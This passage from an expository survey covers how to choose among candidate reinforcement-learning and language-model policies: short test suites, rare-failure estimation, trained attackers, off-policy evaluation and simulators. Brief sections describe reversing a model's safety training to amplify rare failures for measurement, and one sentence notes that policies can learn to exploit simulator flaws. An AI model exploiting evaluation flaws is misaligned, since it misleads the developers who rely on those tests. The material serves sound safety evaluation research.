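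Adaptive tests give different candidates different cases, so their raw scores are not comparable. For the same reason, Morrill and colleagues set aside a version of RPOSST that draws a new short test for each candidate. An ability estimate puts the candidates on a common scale, but it has the same weakness as an Elo rating when some policies beat strong opponents and lose to weak ones.

Choosing the tasks with the lowest scores can also distort a ranking. In simulations from *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, a version of Nash averaging that concentrated on such tasks had an average ranking error of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.003 for plain averages over randomly chosen tasks.

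### Keeping the cases that many policies fail

Developers may also want a short test that exposes faults. Programs that search for failures usually target one policy at a time, and the cases they find may not make other policies fail. Some cases may be impossible for any policy, such as a game position in which the player is about to lose whatever it does.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, select cases that are useful for many policies. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), runs each proposed case on a set of policies and applies three rules:

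- At least one policy must pass, which proves that the case is solvable.
- Cases that more policies fail get a higher difficulty score, equal to the share of policies that fail.
- The cases must differ from one another. MPTCS sorts them into a grid according to how much the policies' experiences vary and how confident the policies are in their actions, and keeps only the hardest case in each cell.

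Betten and colleagues tested MPTCS on simplified versions of four Atari games. Each test case was a starting position, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. They started with failures that a search program had found with one strong policy and used 15 policies to filter them. They then tested 20 other strong policies on the selected cases.

| Game | Original failures confirmed solvable | Other policies' failure rate, one-policy selection | Increase with MPTCS (points) |
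|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% | 5 |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% | 17 |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% | 11 |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% | 6 |

In Breakout, the cases found with one policy made other policies fail only about a quarter of the time, so a test built around one candidate would have been unfair to it and easy for the rest. In Space Invaders, the other policies shared most of one policy's failures. When Betten and colleagues used the difficulty score to guide the search itself, the increases were 23 points in Asterix, 15 in Breakout, 14 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders.

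Using more policies made the cases harder, but with diminishing returns. The highest possible difficulty score with m policies is (m − 1)/m, because at least one policy must pass each case. A sixth policy raises this limit by 3.3 percentage points and a sixteenth by only 0.4, while the compute needed to run each case grows in proportion to m.

The grid kept the test from filling with near-copies. In Space Invaders, the cases that MPTCS chose led to about 31 distinct observations per case, compared with about two for the 2,500 hardest cases chosen without a grid. With the grid, coverage also rose by around half in Asterix and Seaquest but fell slightly in Breakout. Without it, a single policy accounted for 91% of passes in Asterix. That policy would have looked outstanding to a developer using the test, perhaps because it could handle one narrow kind of position.

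The solvability rule would remove the locked gate that made every delivery robot tie at zero under Nash averaging. It would also remove any solvable case that every available policy fails. Such a case can't help us choose among those policies, but it may be a reason to deploy none of them. Because a failure had to happen within ten steps, we can learn little from these experiments about mistakes whose consequences appear later.

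### Predicting a score or exposing faults

A test full of difficult cases is a poor guide to how often a policy will fail in ordinary use. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared the two aims in *Evaluating More with Less*, using published results of AI agents on ten benchmarks. The table gives median results for 13 agents on 100 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate (points) | Cost |
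|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 | $45 |
| Spread across categories | 29 | 1.8 | $47 |
| Hardest according to a language model | 53 | 25.8 | $80 |

The language model rated each task on several aspects of difficulty without seeing any agent's results. The tasks it selected exposed nearly twice as many failures as randomly chosen ones, but they made the agents look far worse than they were. The selected tasks also cost more to run because they were harder. Running all 500 tasks cost $225.

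Spreading the tasks across categories, such as the software project and the length of the description, gave the most accurate success rates on five of the ten benchmarks. On a set of competitive programming problems, however, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

A third aim is to rank the candidates. Ndzomga's rule of keeping tasks of medium difficulty preserved rankings well, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail can't separate them. But when Asgari and colleagues adapted this rule to estimate success rates on SWE-bench Verified, the error was 12.6 points. In Ndzomga's experiments, choosing only the hardest tasks preserved rankings less well than choosing tasks at random, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.82.

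RPOSST is designed to predict scores, so a policy can have a serious fault even when the prediction error is small. Suppose a policy always loses to one of 46 equally weighted opponents and always beats the rest. Its full score is 97.8%, but a short test that leaves out this opponent would give it 100%. The error is only 2.2 points, yet a player who discovers that opponent's strategy could beat the policy every time.

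## Finding rare and worst-case failures before choosing

Running every test case would reveal that a policy always loses to one of 46 opponents, but it may not reveal that a humanoid robot falls once in 100,000 episodes, because random tests seldom reproduce the conditions in which it falls. Several candidates can therefore finish testing with no failures, even though some are much safer than others.

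### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run. It gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and 3,000 show only that it is probably below 0.1%. For 90% confidence, the formula uses 0.1 instead of 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at that confidence level.

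Confirming that a policy's failure rate is below ε takes on the order of 1/ε runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that its car is worth deploying, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without an accident.

The researchers met the same problem with a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000. The chance that 300,000 random test episodes would all miss the fault is

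(1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ 6.5%

so a test as long as the training itself could still suggest that the policy never falls.

Comparing two such policies is even harder. Suppose one falls once in 110,000 episodes and the other once in 330,000. If each is tested for 10,000 episodes, there is an 89% chance that neither falls. With 300,000 episodes each, the safer policy falls less often about three quarters of the time, the two tie about 15% of the time, and the more dangerous one falls less often about 10% of the time.

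Stopping a comparison as soon as the result is clear doesn't reduce testing enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports a method for comparing robot policies that reduces testing by up to 70%, but even a 70% reduction would leave 90,000 of the 300,000 episodes.

### Learning from weaker checkpoints where to look

Uesato and colleagues instead tested policies where they were most likely to fail. Besides the humanoid, they used a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall. Each episode starts with a random pose for the humanoid or a random track shape for the car. A neural network could learn from past failures which starting conditions are dangerous, but a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes produces too few failures to learn from.

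Earlier checkpoints failed much more often, and the researchers could reuse the episodes from training. They left out the beginning of training, when the policies failed constantly, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and 150,000 for the car. They used these episodes to train a failure predictor f(x, θ), which estimates the probability that a policy will fail from starting condition x. The input θ describes how far the policy's training had progressed and how much exploratory noise its actions contained. The predictor estimates the finished policy's failures when θ is set to that policy's values.

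To find a failure, the program draws 10,000 random poses or 1,000 random tracks and runs the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this with a new draw until the policy fails. The table gives medians for five agents on each task.

| Task | Episodes to first failure, random | Episodes to first failure, guided | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
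| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, random testing would take about 77 hours to find a failure. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions but could still fail from others.

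### From a first failure to a failure rate

Importance sampling turns results from mostly dangerous conditions into an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. It gives a result less weight the more the test over-represents its starting condition. The program draws a condition x at random and accepts it for testing with probability √f(x). If it rejects x, it draws another. After T tests, the estimated failure rate is

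P̂ = (Z / T) × Σ Cₜ / √f(xₜ)

where Cₜ is 1 if test t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. Z is the average of √f over a large number of ordinary starting conditions, which the program can compute without running the policy. The estimate is right on average even if f is inaccurate, provided f is never zero where the policy can fail. A more accurate f reduces the number of tests needed, and the square root gives the lowest variance when f is exact.

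Suppose one starting condition in 1,000 is dangerous, with a 25% chance of failure, and the rest have a one-in-a-million chance. The true failure rate is about 1 in 4,000. If f predicts these chances exactly, the program accepts dangerous conditions with probability 0.5 and safe ones with probability 0.001. About a third of the tests then use dangerous conditions, and about 8.3% of all tests end in failure. Z, the average acceptance probability, is about 0.0015, so each failure from a dangerous condition counts as 0.0015 / 0.5 = 0.003 of a failure. Multiplying 8.3% by 0.003 gives about 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, which matches the true rate.

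Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. The guided method needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. This reduction is much smaller than the one for finding a first failure, because estimating the rate accurately requires tests that cover every important kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

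### Choosing among 50 humanoid policies

The same estimates can rank candidates. Uesato and colleagues took 50 checkpoints spread evenly over a humanoid's training, again leaving out the beginning. After an average of 10,000 random episodes per checkpoint, 36 of the 50 had never fallen. Random testing could not rank those 36, so a developer would have had to pick one blindly. The guided method quickly made the weaker checkpoints fail, and the one it chose was more than three times as robust, measured by the expected number of episodes until a fall.

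To check the choices, the researchers ran 160,000 random episodes on every checkpoint, or 8 million in total, which took 231 days of processor time. Robustness went up and down during training, so the last checkpoint was not a safe default. Two checkpoints never fell, but the researchers counted each as falling once in 160,000 episodes, which is partly why they call the threefold advantage conservative. By the 3/n rule, however, zero falls in 160,000 episodes only rules out rates above about 1 in 53,000, so even this check could not show which of the best checkpoints was safest.

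### When a strong policy fails in new ways

The method assumes that weak and strong policies fail in related ways, though not necessarily equally often. If a finished policy is ten times safer than an earlier checkpoint from every starting condition, a predictor that overestimates the finished policy's risk tenfold throughout still selects the right starting conditions to test. The error also cancels out of the estimate, because it changes Z and √f by the same factor.

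Guided testing is less reliable when the finished policy fails in a new way. In the example above, suppose the policy also fails 25% of the time in another 1 in 1,000 conditions, which the predictor rates as safe because the earlier checkpoints handled them well. The true failure rate is now about 1 in 2,000. The estimate is still right on average, but 1,000 guided tests have about an 85% chance of finding none of the new failures, which leaves the estimate near 1 in 4,000, half the true rate. Otherwise, a single new failure typically raises it to about 3.5 times the true rate.

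Missed failures matter even more when choosing between policies, because a developer who picks the policy with the lowest estimated failure rate may favour one whose failures the predictor misses. All 50 humanoid policies came from one training run, so they probably shared more weaknesses than policies trained with different seeds or rewards would. A predictor trained on policies from one run could make those from another look safer than they are.

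Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It would catch a common failure that the predictor missed, but probably not a rare one. Another option is to keep updating the predictor. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a similar predictor learns from the robot policy in training, and new runs update it after each round. The predictor can learn about new weaknesses, but only once the current policy has failed often enough to reveal them.

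### Newer ways to measure rare failures

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the truck didn't crash once in 2,000 episodes.

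They then trained two programs to choose the errors, each for 1,000 episodes. The first, adaptive stress testing, used reinforcement learning to look for probable errors that cause a crash, and it caused one in 94.6% of 300 test episodes. The second, a diffusion model that learned to generate dangerous patterns of error, caused only nine crashes in 300 episodes. But its errors were far more likely under the assumed sensor noise, and its crashes were more varied, while stress testing tended to repeat one kind of failure.

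Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash on the road. In four of the diffusion model's nine crashes, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Developers comparing two driving policies would have to separate these crashes from ones that a better policy could have prevented.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, 82% of an OpenAI model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their program starts with random values, shifts towards those that appear in failures, and uses importance sampling to correct the estimated failure rate for that shift. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random testing to reach the same precision.

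On another problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate when answering by majority vote over 16 attempts. Their failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference that an ordinary benchmark would not detect. Kim and colleagues excluded model-problem pairs with too few failures to measure, so they have not shown that the method works for the rarest failures.

A language model can also fail on a fixed prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights until a chosen event becomes common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would produce it. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling. The researchers used artificial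 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens (words or parts of words), so that they could check the estimates against reliable reference values.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change that this training made to the probability of each next token, and keep going past the original model until failures are common. On their scale, the safety-trained model is at −1 and the original at 0. If the failure rate at a higher level α is P, and its logarithm rises with slope s, the estimated rate at a lower level β is

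P̂(β) = P × exp((β − α)s)

In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at level 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the safety-trained model would fail about 3 times in 100,000. But an error of 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate threefold.

In 37 of 41 tests, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. Importance sampling on the same outputs was often more accurate, but it became unreliable when the amplified model didn't produce the kinds of failure that mattered. On one coding task, its estimate was 1.3% of the directly counted rate, while the extrapolated estimate was 131%. Extrapolation also made large errors, including one estimate that was 12% of the direct count. An error of up to threefold may be acceptable for deciding whether a model is safe enough, but it is too large for ranking two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of 2.4.

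### Training an attacker against each finalist

An opponent can deliberately cause a policy's worst failure, even if that failure is rare in ordinary play. An attack that works on one policy can fail against another, as the KataGo experiments showed, so each finalist needs new attackers trained against it, with the same algorithm, amount of computation and number of seeds for every finalist. Developers can then compare the attackers' win rates, or how much training the attackers needed to reach a given win rate. They can also play every attacker against every finalist and record each finalist's worst result, which requires only extra games.

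Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call such an attacker an approximate best response. Their attacker combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it can consult the victim's policy during the search. They first tested it on two games small enough to compute the exact best response. Against agents trained by reinforcement learning, it achieved 97% of the maximum gain in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker, a simplified card game. A nearly unexploitable program also beat the Leduc agents but won only about a third as much per game as the attacker did, which shows that even a match against an excellent player can greatly understate a policy's weakness.

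How hard a policy is to attack can be more informative than its exploitability. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, but an attacker needs much more training to beat the strong program. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against checkpoints of a chess program. The attackers beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps, but none from 100,000 steps or later. This doesn't prove that the later checkpoints were robust, since the researchers believe the attackers never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, their attackers succeeded however much the victim searched, but took much longer when it searched more.

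Ranking candidate policies by win rate can give a different order than ranking them by how much training an attacker needs to exploit them, as happened with the self-play and population-trained agents in Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag experiments.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attacker's average winnings against a policy are only a lower bound on its exploitability, so using them to rank the finalists can give the wrong order if the bound is close to the true value for one finalist and far below it for another.

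This happened in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). Its attacker, called local best response, needs no training. It uses the opponent's policy and past bets to calculate how likely the opponent is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then makes the bet that would earn the most if neither player bet again. The table shows its average winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, against four competition programs when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

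| When the attacker could bet | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Only in the last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

An attacker that could bet from the start committed its money too early, and Act1 looked by far the most exploitable. When the attacker waited to bet, it won more from every program, and Act1 looked the least exploitable. All eight numbers are lower bounds, so the higher one for each program is more informative, but a better attacker could change the order again. Act1 had lost to Slumbot in the 2016 competition, where less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top programs. Each of the four programs lost far more to the attacker that waited than the 750 thousandths per hand it would have lost by always folding.

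An attack can lose even to an exploitable policy. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that distinguished every possible hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When their attacker was limited to those sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a perfect opponent with the same limit would have won 90 thousandths. When the attacker could use all 56 sizes, but only in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 thousandths.

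Using more than one kind of attacker helps because a single attacker can seriously underestimate some weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared their trained attacker with local best response on simple poker strategies of known exploitability. Against random play, the trained attacker achieved 99% of the maximum gain and local best response achieved 65%. Against a strategy that always calls, the trained attacker achieved 69% and local best response achieved 99%.

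The main obstacle to training attackers is the amount of computation it takes. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day to train one attacker in a large game. Training three attackers against each of ten finalists would take 30 such runs, so developers may first need to narrow the pool with a test that takes less computation.

### Robustness at one attack strength

An attacker can also interfere with what a policy observes, and the attack's strength affects which policy looks best. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) tested this on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot. Their main attack shifts the robot's observations in the direction expected to reduce its return the most, and the size of the shift is the attack's strength.

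Policies trained at one attack strength did well at that strength, but their robustness did not carry over well to much weaker or stronger attacks. Policies trained with randomly varied strengths worked over a wider range.

Schott and colleagues did better still by adapting the strength to the situation. They compare a robot crossing open ground, which can recover from a large disturbance, with one on a narrow bridge, which can't. Their method looks for the strongest attack that still leaves a set fraction α of the possible return within reach:

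achievable return ≥ worst-case return + α × (normal return − worst-case return)

If the normal return is 10,000, the worst case is 1,000 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 6,400 must remain achievable. The method estimates these returns with neural networks, so it can't guarantee this in practice. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than training with random attack strengths, both with and without attacks. Policies trained for one attack strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength but worse at others. The experiments used three seeds per setting and attacked only the observations of this one robot.

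If the candidate policies were trained against attacks of different strengths, testing them at a single strength will favour those trained close to it. Developers can instead measure each finalist's return at several attack strengths, including zero. If one finalist does better against weak attacks and another against strong ones, the choice depends on how strong the disturbances in deployment are likely to be.

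## Ranking candidates from logged data and simulators

Searching for rare failures and training attackers both take thousands of runs, which is seldom practical on a physical robot. Some candidates are also unsafe to try. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators stopped testing one policy on a cabinet after two trials because it might have damaged the robot. Developers therefore often rank candidates using a proxy, such as logged data from another policy or a simulation of the real setting, and save real trials for the most promising ones.

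### Estimating a policy's value from another policy's records

Suppose a delivery company has records of 1,000 deliveries by its current robot, which chooses at random between two routes. It took the road 800 times and succeeded in 480 of those deliveries (60%), and took the park 200 times and succeeded in 180 (90%). A candidate policy would take the park 90% of the time. Estimating the candidate's success rate from these records, without running it, is called off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling can do this too, by giving more weight to the deliveries that the candidate would have made more often:

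V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

Gᵢ is the return of recorded episode i, which here is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the candidate would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the logged policy would. A park delivery has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a road delivery has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The candidate's estimated success rate is (4.5 × 180 + 0.125 × 480)/1,000, or 87%.

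If a delivery involves several such choices, its weight is the product of the ratios for each choice. The weights still average 1, but their variance grows exponentially with the number of choices. A common rule of thumb estimates how many direct runs of the candidate would be equally informative by dividing the number of records by the average squared weight.

| Choices per delivery | Average squared weight | Direct runs that 1,000 records are worth |
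|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 246 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 61 |
| 3 | 67 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,107 | 0.9 |

With five choices, the candidate would take the park all five times in 59% of deliveries, but the logged policy does so only once in 3,125. There is a 73% chance that the 1,000 records contain no such delivery, in which case the estimate will usually be far too low. If they contain one and it succeeded, that delivery has a weight of 1,845 and adds 1.85 to the estimated success rate, even though the true rate can't exceed 1.

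### Candidates that act unlike the logged policy

If the current robot never enters the park, its records can't show what would happen there. Other off-policy evaluation methods fill such gaps with predictions. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a network to predict the return a candidate would get after each recorded action. The training target is the recorded reward plus the network's own prediction for the candidate's next action. When the records contain no similar action, nothing corrects that prediction, and any error spreads to the predictions for earlier steps. The winner's curse makes such errors especially harmful when the predictions are used to choose a candidate.

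*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a benchmark that tests whether off-policy evaluation methods are good enough for selecting policies. It includes 10 to 96 policies per task and runs each one for at least 1,000 episodes to establish its true value. One half of the benchmark uses varied data and candidates trained on that data. The other half is closer to practice. Its data come from sources such as human operators, and its candidates were trained separately, so they may act quite differently from the behavior in the data.

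Besides the size of the errors, DOPE measures rank correlation and regret. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's estimated and true ranks among n policies. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, around 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Regret is the true value of the best candidate minus that of the candidate chosen. A variant, regret@k, uses the best of the top k candidates, which suits developers who can afford to try k of them in reality.

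*Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that importance sampling and two other methods in DOPE had large errors and sometimes negative correlations with the true ranks. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) compared its own method with several established ones on 12 tasks, and each established method had a negative rank correlation on at least one task.

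Off-policy estimates are much better for candidates that stay close to the logged behaviour. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the estimates had rank correlations with actual performance above 0.9 on most tasks for policies from two algorithms that encourage staying close. For policies from D4PG, which does not, the correlation was quite low on the hardest walking and running tasks. Logged data may therefore work well for ranking cautious variants of the current policy but poorly for identifying a new policy that is much better.

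### When offline selection is feasible

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, choosing the best candidate is no easier than estimating the value of each. Imagine adding a choice at the start of a task between taking a guaranteed reward r and continuing with some policy π. A reliable selection method will choose to continue only if π is worth more than r. Repeating the selection with r at the midpoint of the range of possible values halves that range each time. If the value of π is between 0 and 1, seven selections narrow it to within 0.01. Any reliable selection method can therefore also estimate values, so it can't need substantially less data than estimation does.

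The number of recorded episodes needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

A^(H−1) / ε²

where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the acceptable regret. With two actions, 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, this is about 52 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound applies whichever policy collected the data.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can work with a reasonable amount of data if the records cover what every candidate does and the network can represent the candidates' values. Another method uses the value predictions that each candidate learned in training and chooses the candidate with the smallest Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent the predictions are from one step to the next. This can need less data, but the records must also cover an optimal policy, and at least one candidate's predictions must be nearly right. Otherwise, the method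 can reject the best policy. For example, if a candidate's predictions are all exactly 100 times too high, they are very inconsistent with the rewards but still rank every action correctly.

On two simple control tasks, Liu and colleagues got consistently good results by using FQE to shortlist ten candidates and Bellman errors to pick one. On the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, where they could not control how well the data covered the candidates, neither FQE nor Bellman errors consistently beat choosing at random. Selecting by Bellman error tended to favour Breakout policies with little training, probably because their predicted returns were small, which kept the errors small.

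### Spending a small budget of real trials

A few real trials can correct a misleading offline ranking. Konyushkova and colleagues choose which candidate to test in each trial using a Gaussian process, a statistical model of all the candidates' values. The model starts from the offline estimates and treats them as noisy measurements. For example, an offline estimate with a standard deviation of 10 points counts as much as four trials with a standard deviation of 20 points each.

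The model also assumes that policies which act alike have similar values. It measures the average difference d between the actions that two policies would take in a sample of recorded situations, and sets the covariance of their values to σ² exp(−d/l), where σ and l are fitted constants. Testing one checkpoint therefore changes the estimates for others that act similarly.

The next trial goes to the policy with the highest value of

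estimated value + √β × standard deviation

where β sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose policy A has an estimated success rate of 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and policy B has 65% with a standard deviation of 10. If β is 1, their scores are 73 and 75, so B gets the next trial although A is the current favourite.

The researchers tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, with 50 or 200 candidates for each. It did better than offline estimates alone after a few trials, and on simulated robot-arm tasks it cut their regret by more than half within 100 trials. Spreading the trials evenly and ignoring the offline estimates did worse than using those estimates with no trials. Going from 25 to 200 candidates barely affected the method, because the larger pool was hardly more varied. But when the offline estimates came from one of the poor methods in DOPE, ignoring them could give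 better results.

Although FQE ranked the policies very well on a real robot that stacks objects, the new method achieved lower regret with fewer than 200 evaluations, but its results varied a lot. The researchers also used the model to pick five of 69 checkpoints from one training run. In real trials, all five scored between about 1.6% and 5% higher than the checkpoint previously considered best. These margins are small, and the highest of the five scores is probably partly due to luck.

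The method relies on a separate safety controller to stop dangerous behaviour. Without one, it could try a harmful policy because that policy's value is uncertain.

### Which ranking errors matter

A simulator can test candidates in situations that the logged data don't contain. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that approximate physical ones, to test policies trained on data from real robots. They adjusted the simulated joints until replayed actions moved the simulated arm along the path the real arm had taken, placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones.

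One task was to pick up an empty Coke can. The researchers ran six policies 75 times each on a real robot, and then in simulation:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

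The simulation reverses the order of the top three policies, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.77. But the real difference between first and third is only 69 successes against 64, which could easily be chance. Rank correlation penalizes a swap by the number of places involved, however close the policies are in performance. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it penalizes a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship is curved. It can also change drastically because of noise when the policies perform similarly.

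Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). The violation for policies i and j is the difference between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. MMRV averages each policy's largest violation, so lower is better. In the table, the largest violations are 0.067 for both the early and the fully trained RT-1, 0.054 for RT-2-X and zero for the rest, which gives an MMRV of 0.031.

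Suppose a second simulator's only mistake is to swap RT-1-X and Octo-Base. Its rank correlation is 0.94, better than SIMPLER's 0.77, but its MMRV is 0.156, five times worse than SIMPLER's, because the two policies' real success rates differ by 47 percentage points. A developer who needs only one policy would still do better with the second simulator, because it ranks the best policy first, while SIMPLER's first choice has a regret of 6.7 points. Rank correlation and MMRV both measure the quality of the whole ranking, so a developer should also look at regret.

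### How well SIMPLER predicted real results

Across three tasks with the six policies, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and a Pearson correlation of 0.92. Ranking the policies by how closely they reproduced recorded actions gave an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.31. In six of the eight reported tasks, the policy with the highest simulated success rate was also the best on the real robot. In the other two, its real success rate was 7 and 17 percentage points below that of the best policy. Four of the eight tasks had only three candidates, which made the best one easier to pick.

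The appearance of the scene mattered more than the exact physics. Changing the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction eightfold left the MMRV at 0.031. But Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulated arm in its original colours and succeeded 29% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. To test whether the policies were also sensitive to the real arm's appearance, the researchers covered it in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%. In this case the simulation had correctly predicted which policy would be more sensitive before anyone tried the change on the real robot.

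This sensitivity also makes simulated rankings underrate some candidates. *AutoEval* (2025) found that Open-π₀ did very badly in SIMPLER at putting a toy aubergine in a sink, but had a high success rate on the real robot. A developer who used SIMPLER to screen candidates would have discarded it. *AutoEval* instead automates the trials on real robots, which cut the human time needed by more than 99%.

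Candidates trained in simulation can also learn to exploit the simulator's imperfections, as navigation policies did in earlier research that Li and colleagues cite. Testing such policies in the same simulator would reward the exploit.

### Video models as simulators

Building a simulated scene by hand takes work, especially for objects with moving parts. A learned video model can replace the hand-built scene. It takes a camera image and the robot's next action and generates the images that would follow. The policy uses these images to choose another action, and the cycle repeats. A second model that can interpret images and text then classifies whether the robot completed the task.

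The resulting rankings can be very accurate. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with real-world evaluation. Both correlations would probably be lower among close finalists, whose performance spans a narrower range.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its video model tended to underestimate policies when their actions resembled its training data and to overestimate them when they didn't. The model still ranked the tested policies correctly, but such errors could reverse a close comparison. For example, if a policy with familiar actions succeeds 60% of the time and one with unfamiliar actions succeeds 50% of the time, a model that underestimates the first by 8 points and overestimates the second by 8 would rank the worse policy first, at 58% to 52%.

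*GigaWorld-1* (2026) tests video models on scenes with unfamiliar object appearances, object types and backgrounds, and compares success rates in the generated videos with real success rates on robot tasks. Earlier models often overestimated success, while the paper's own model stayed much closer to the real rates. A model that accurately reproduces recorded videos may still evaluate policies poorly, because it also has to show a failure when a policy's actions would cause one.

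A video model that has been checked against old policies may still evaluate new ones inaccurately. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Developers could check for this by including at least one new kind of policy in each round of real trials.

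### RoboArena's varied real-world tests

Real trials usually repeat a fixed set of tasks under conditions that are as similar as possible. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboArena* that this is too narrow for generalist policies, which should follow many different instructions in many places.

They compared seven such policies at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, an evaluator arranged a scene and wrote an instruction, both of their own choosing, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator didn't know which policies they were. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, stated a preference and explained it. In 11% of comparisons, the preference didn't match the progress scores. In one such case, both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed, but the evaluator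 preferred the one that didn't drop it on the way.

The researchers collected 612 comparisons and combined the preferences in a rating model related to Elo. The model also estimates task difficulty and allows a policy to be better at some kinds of task than others.

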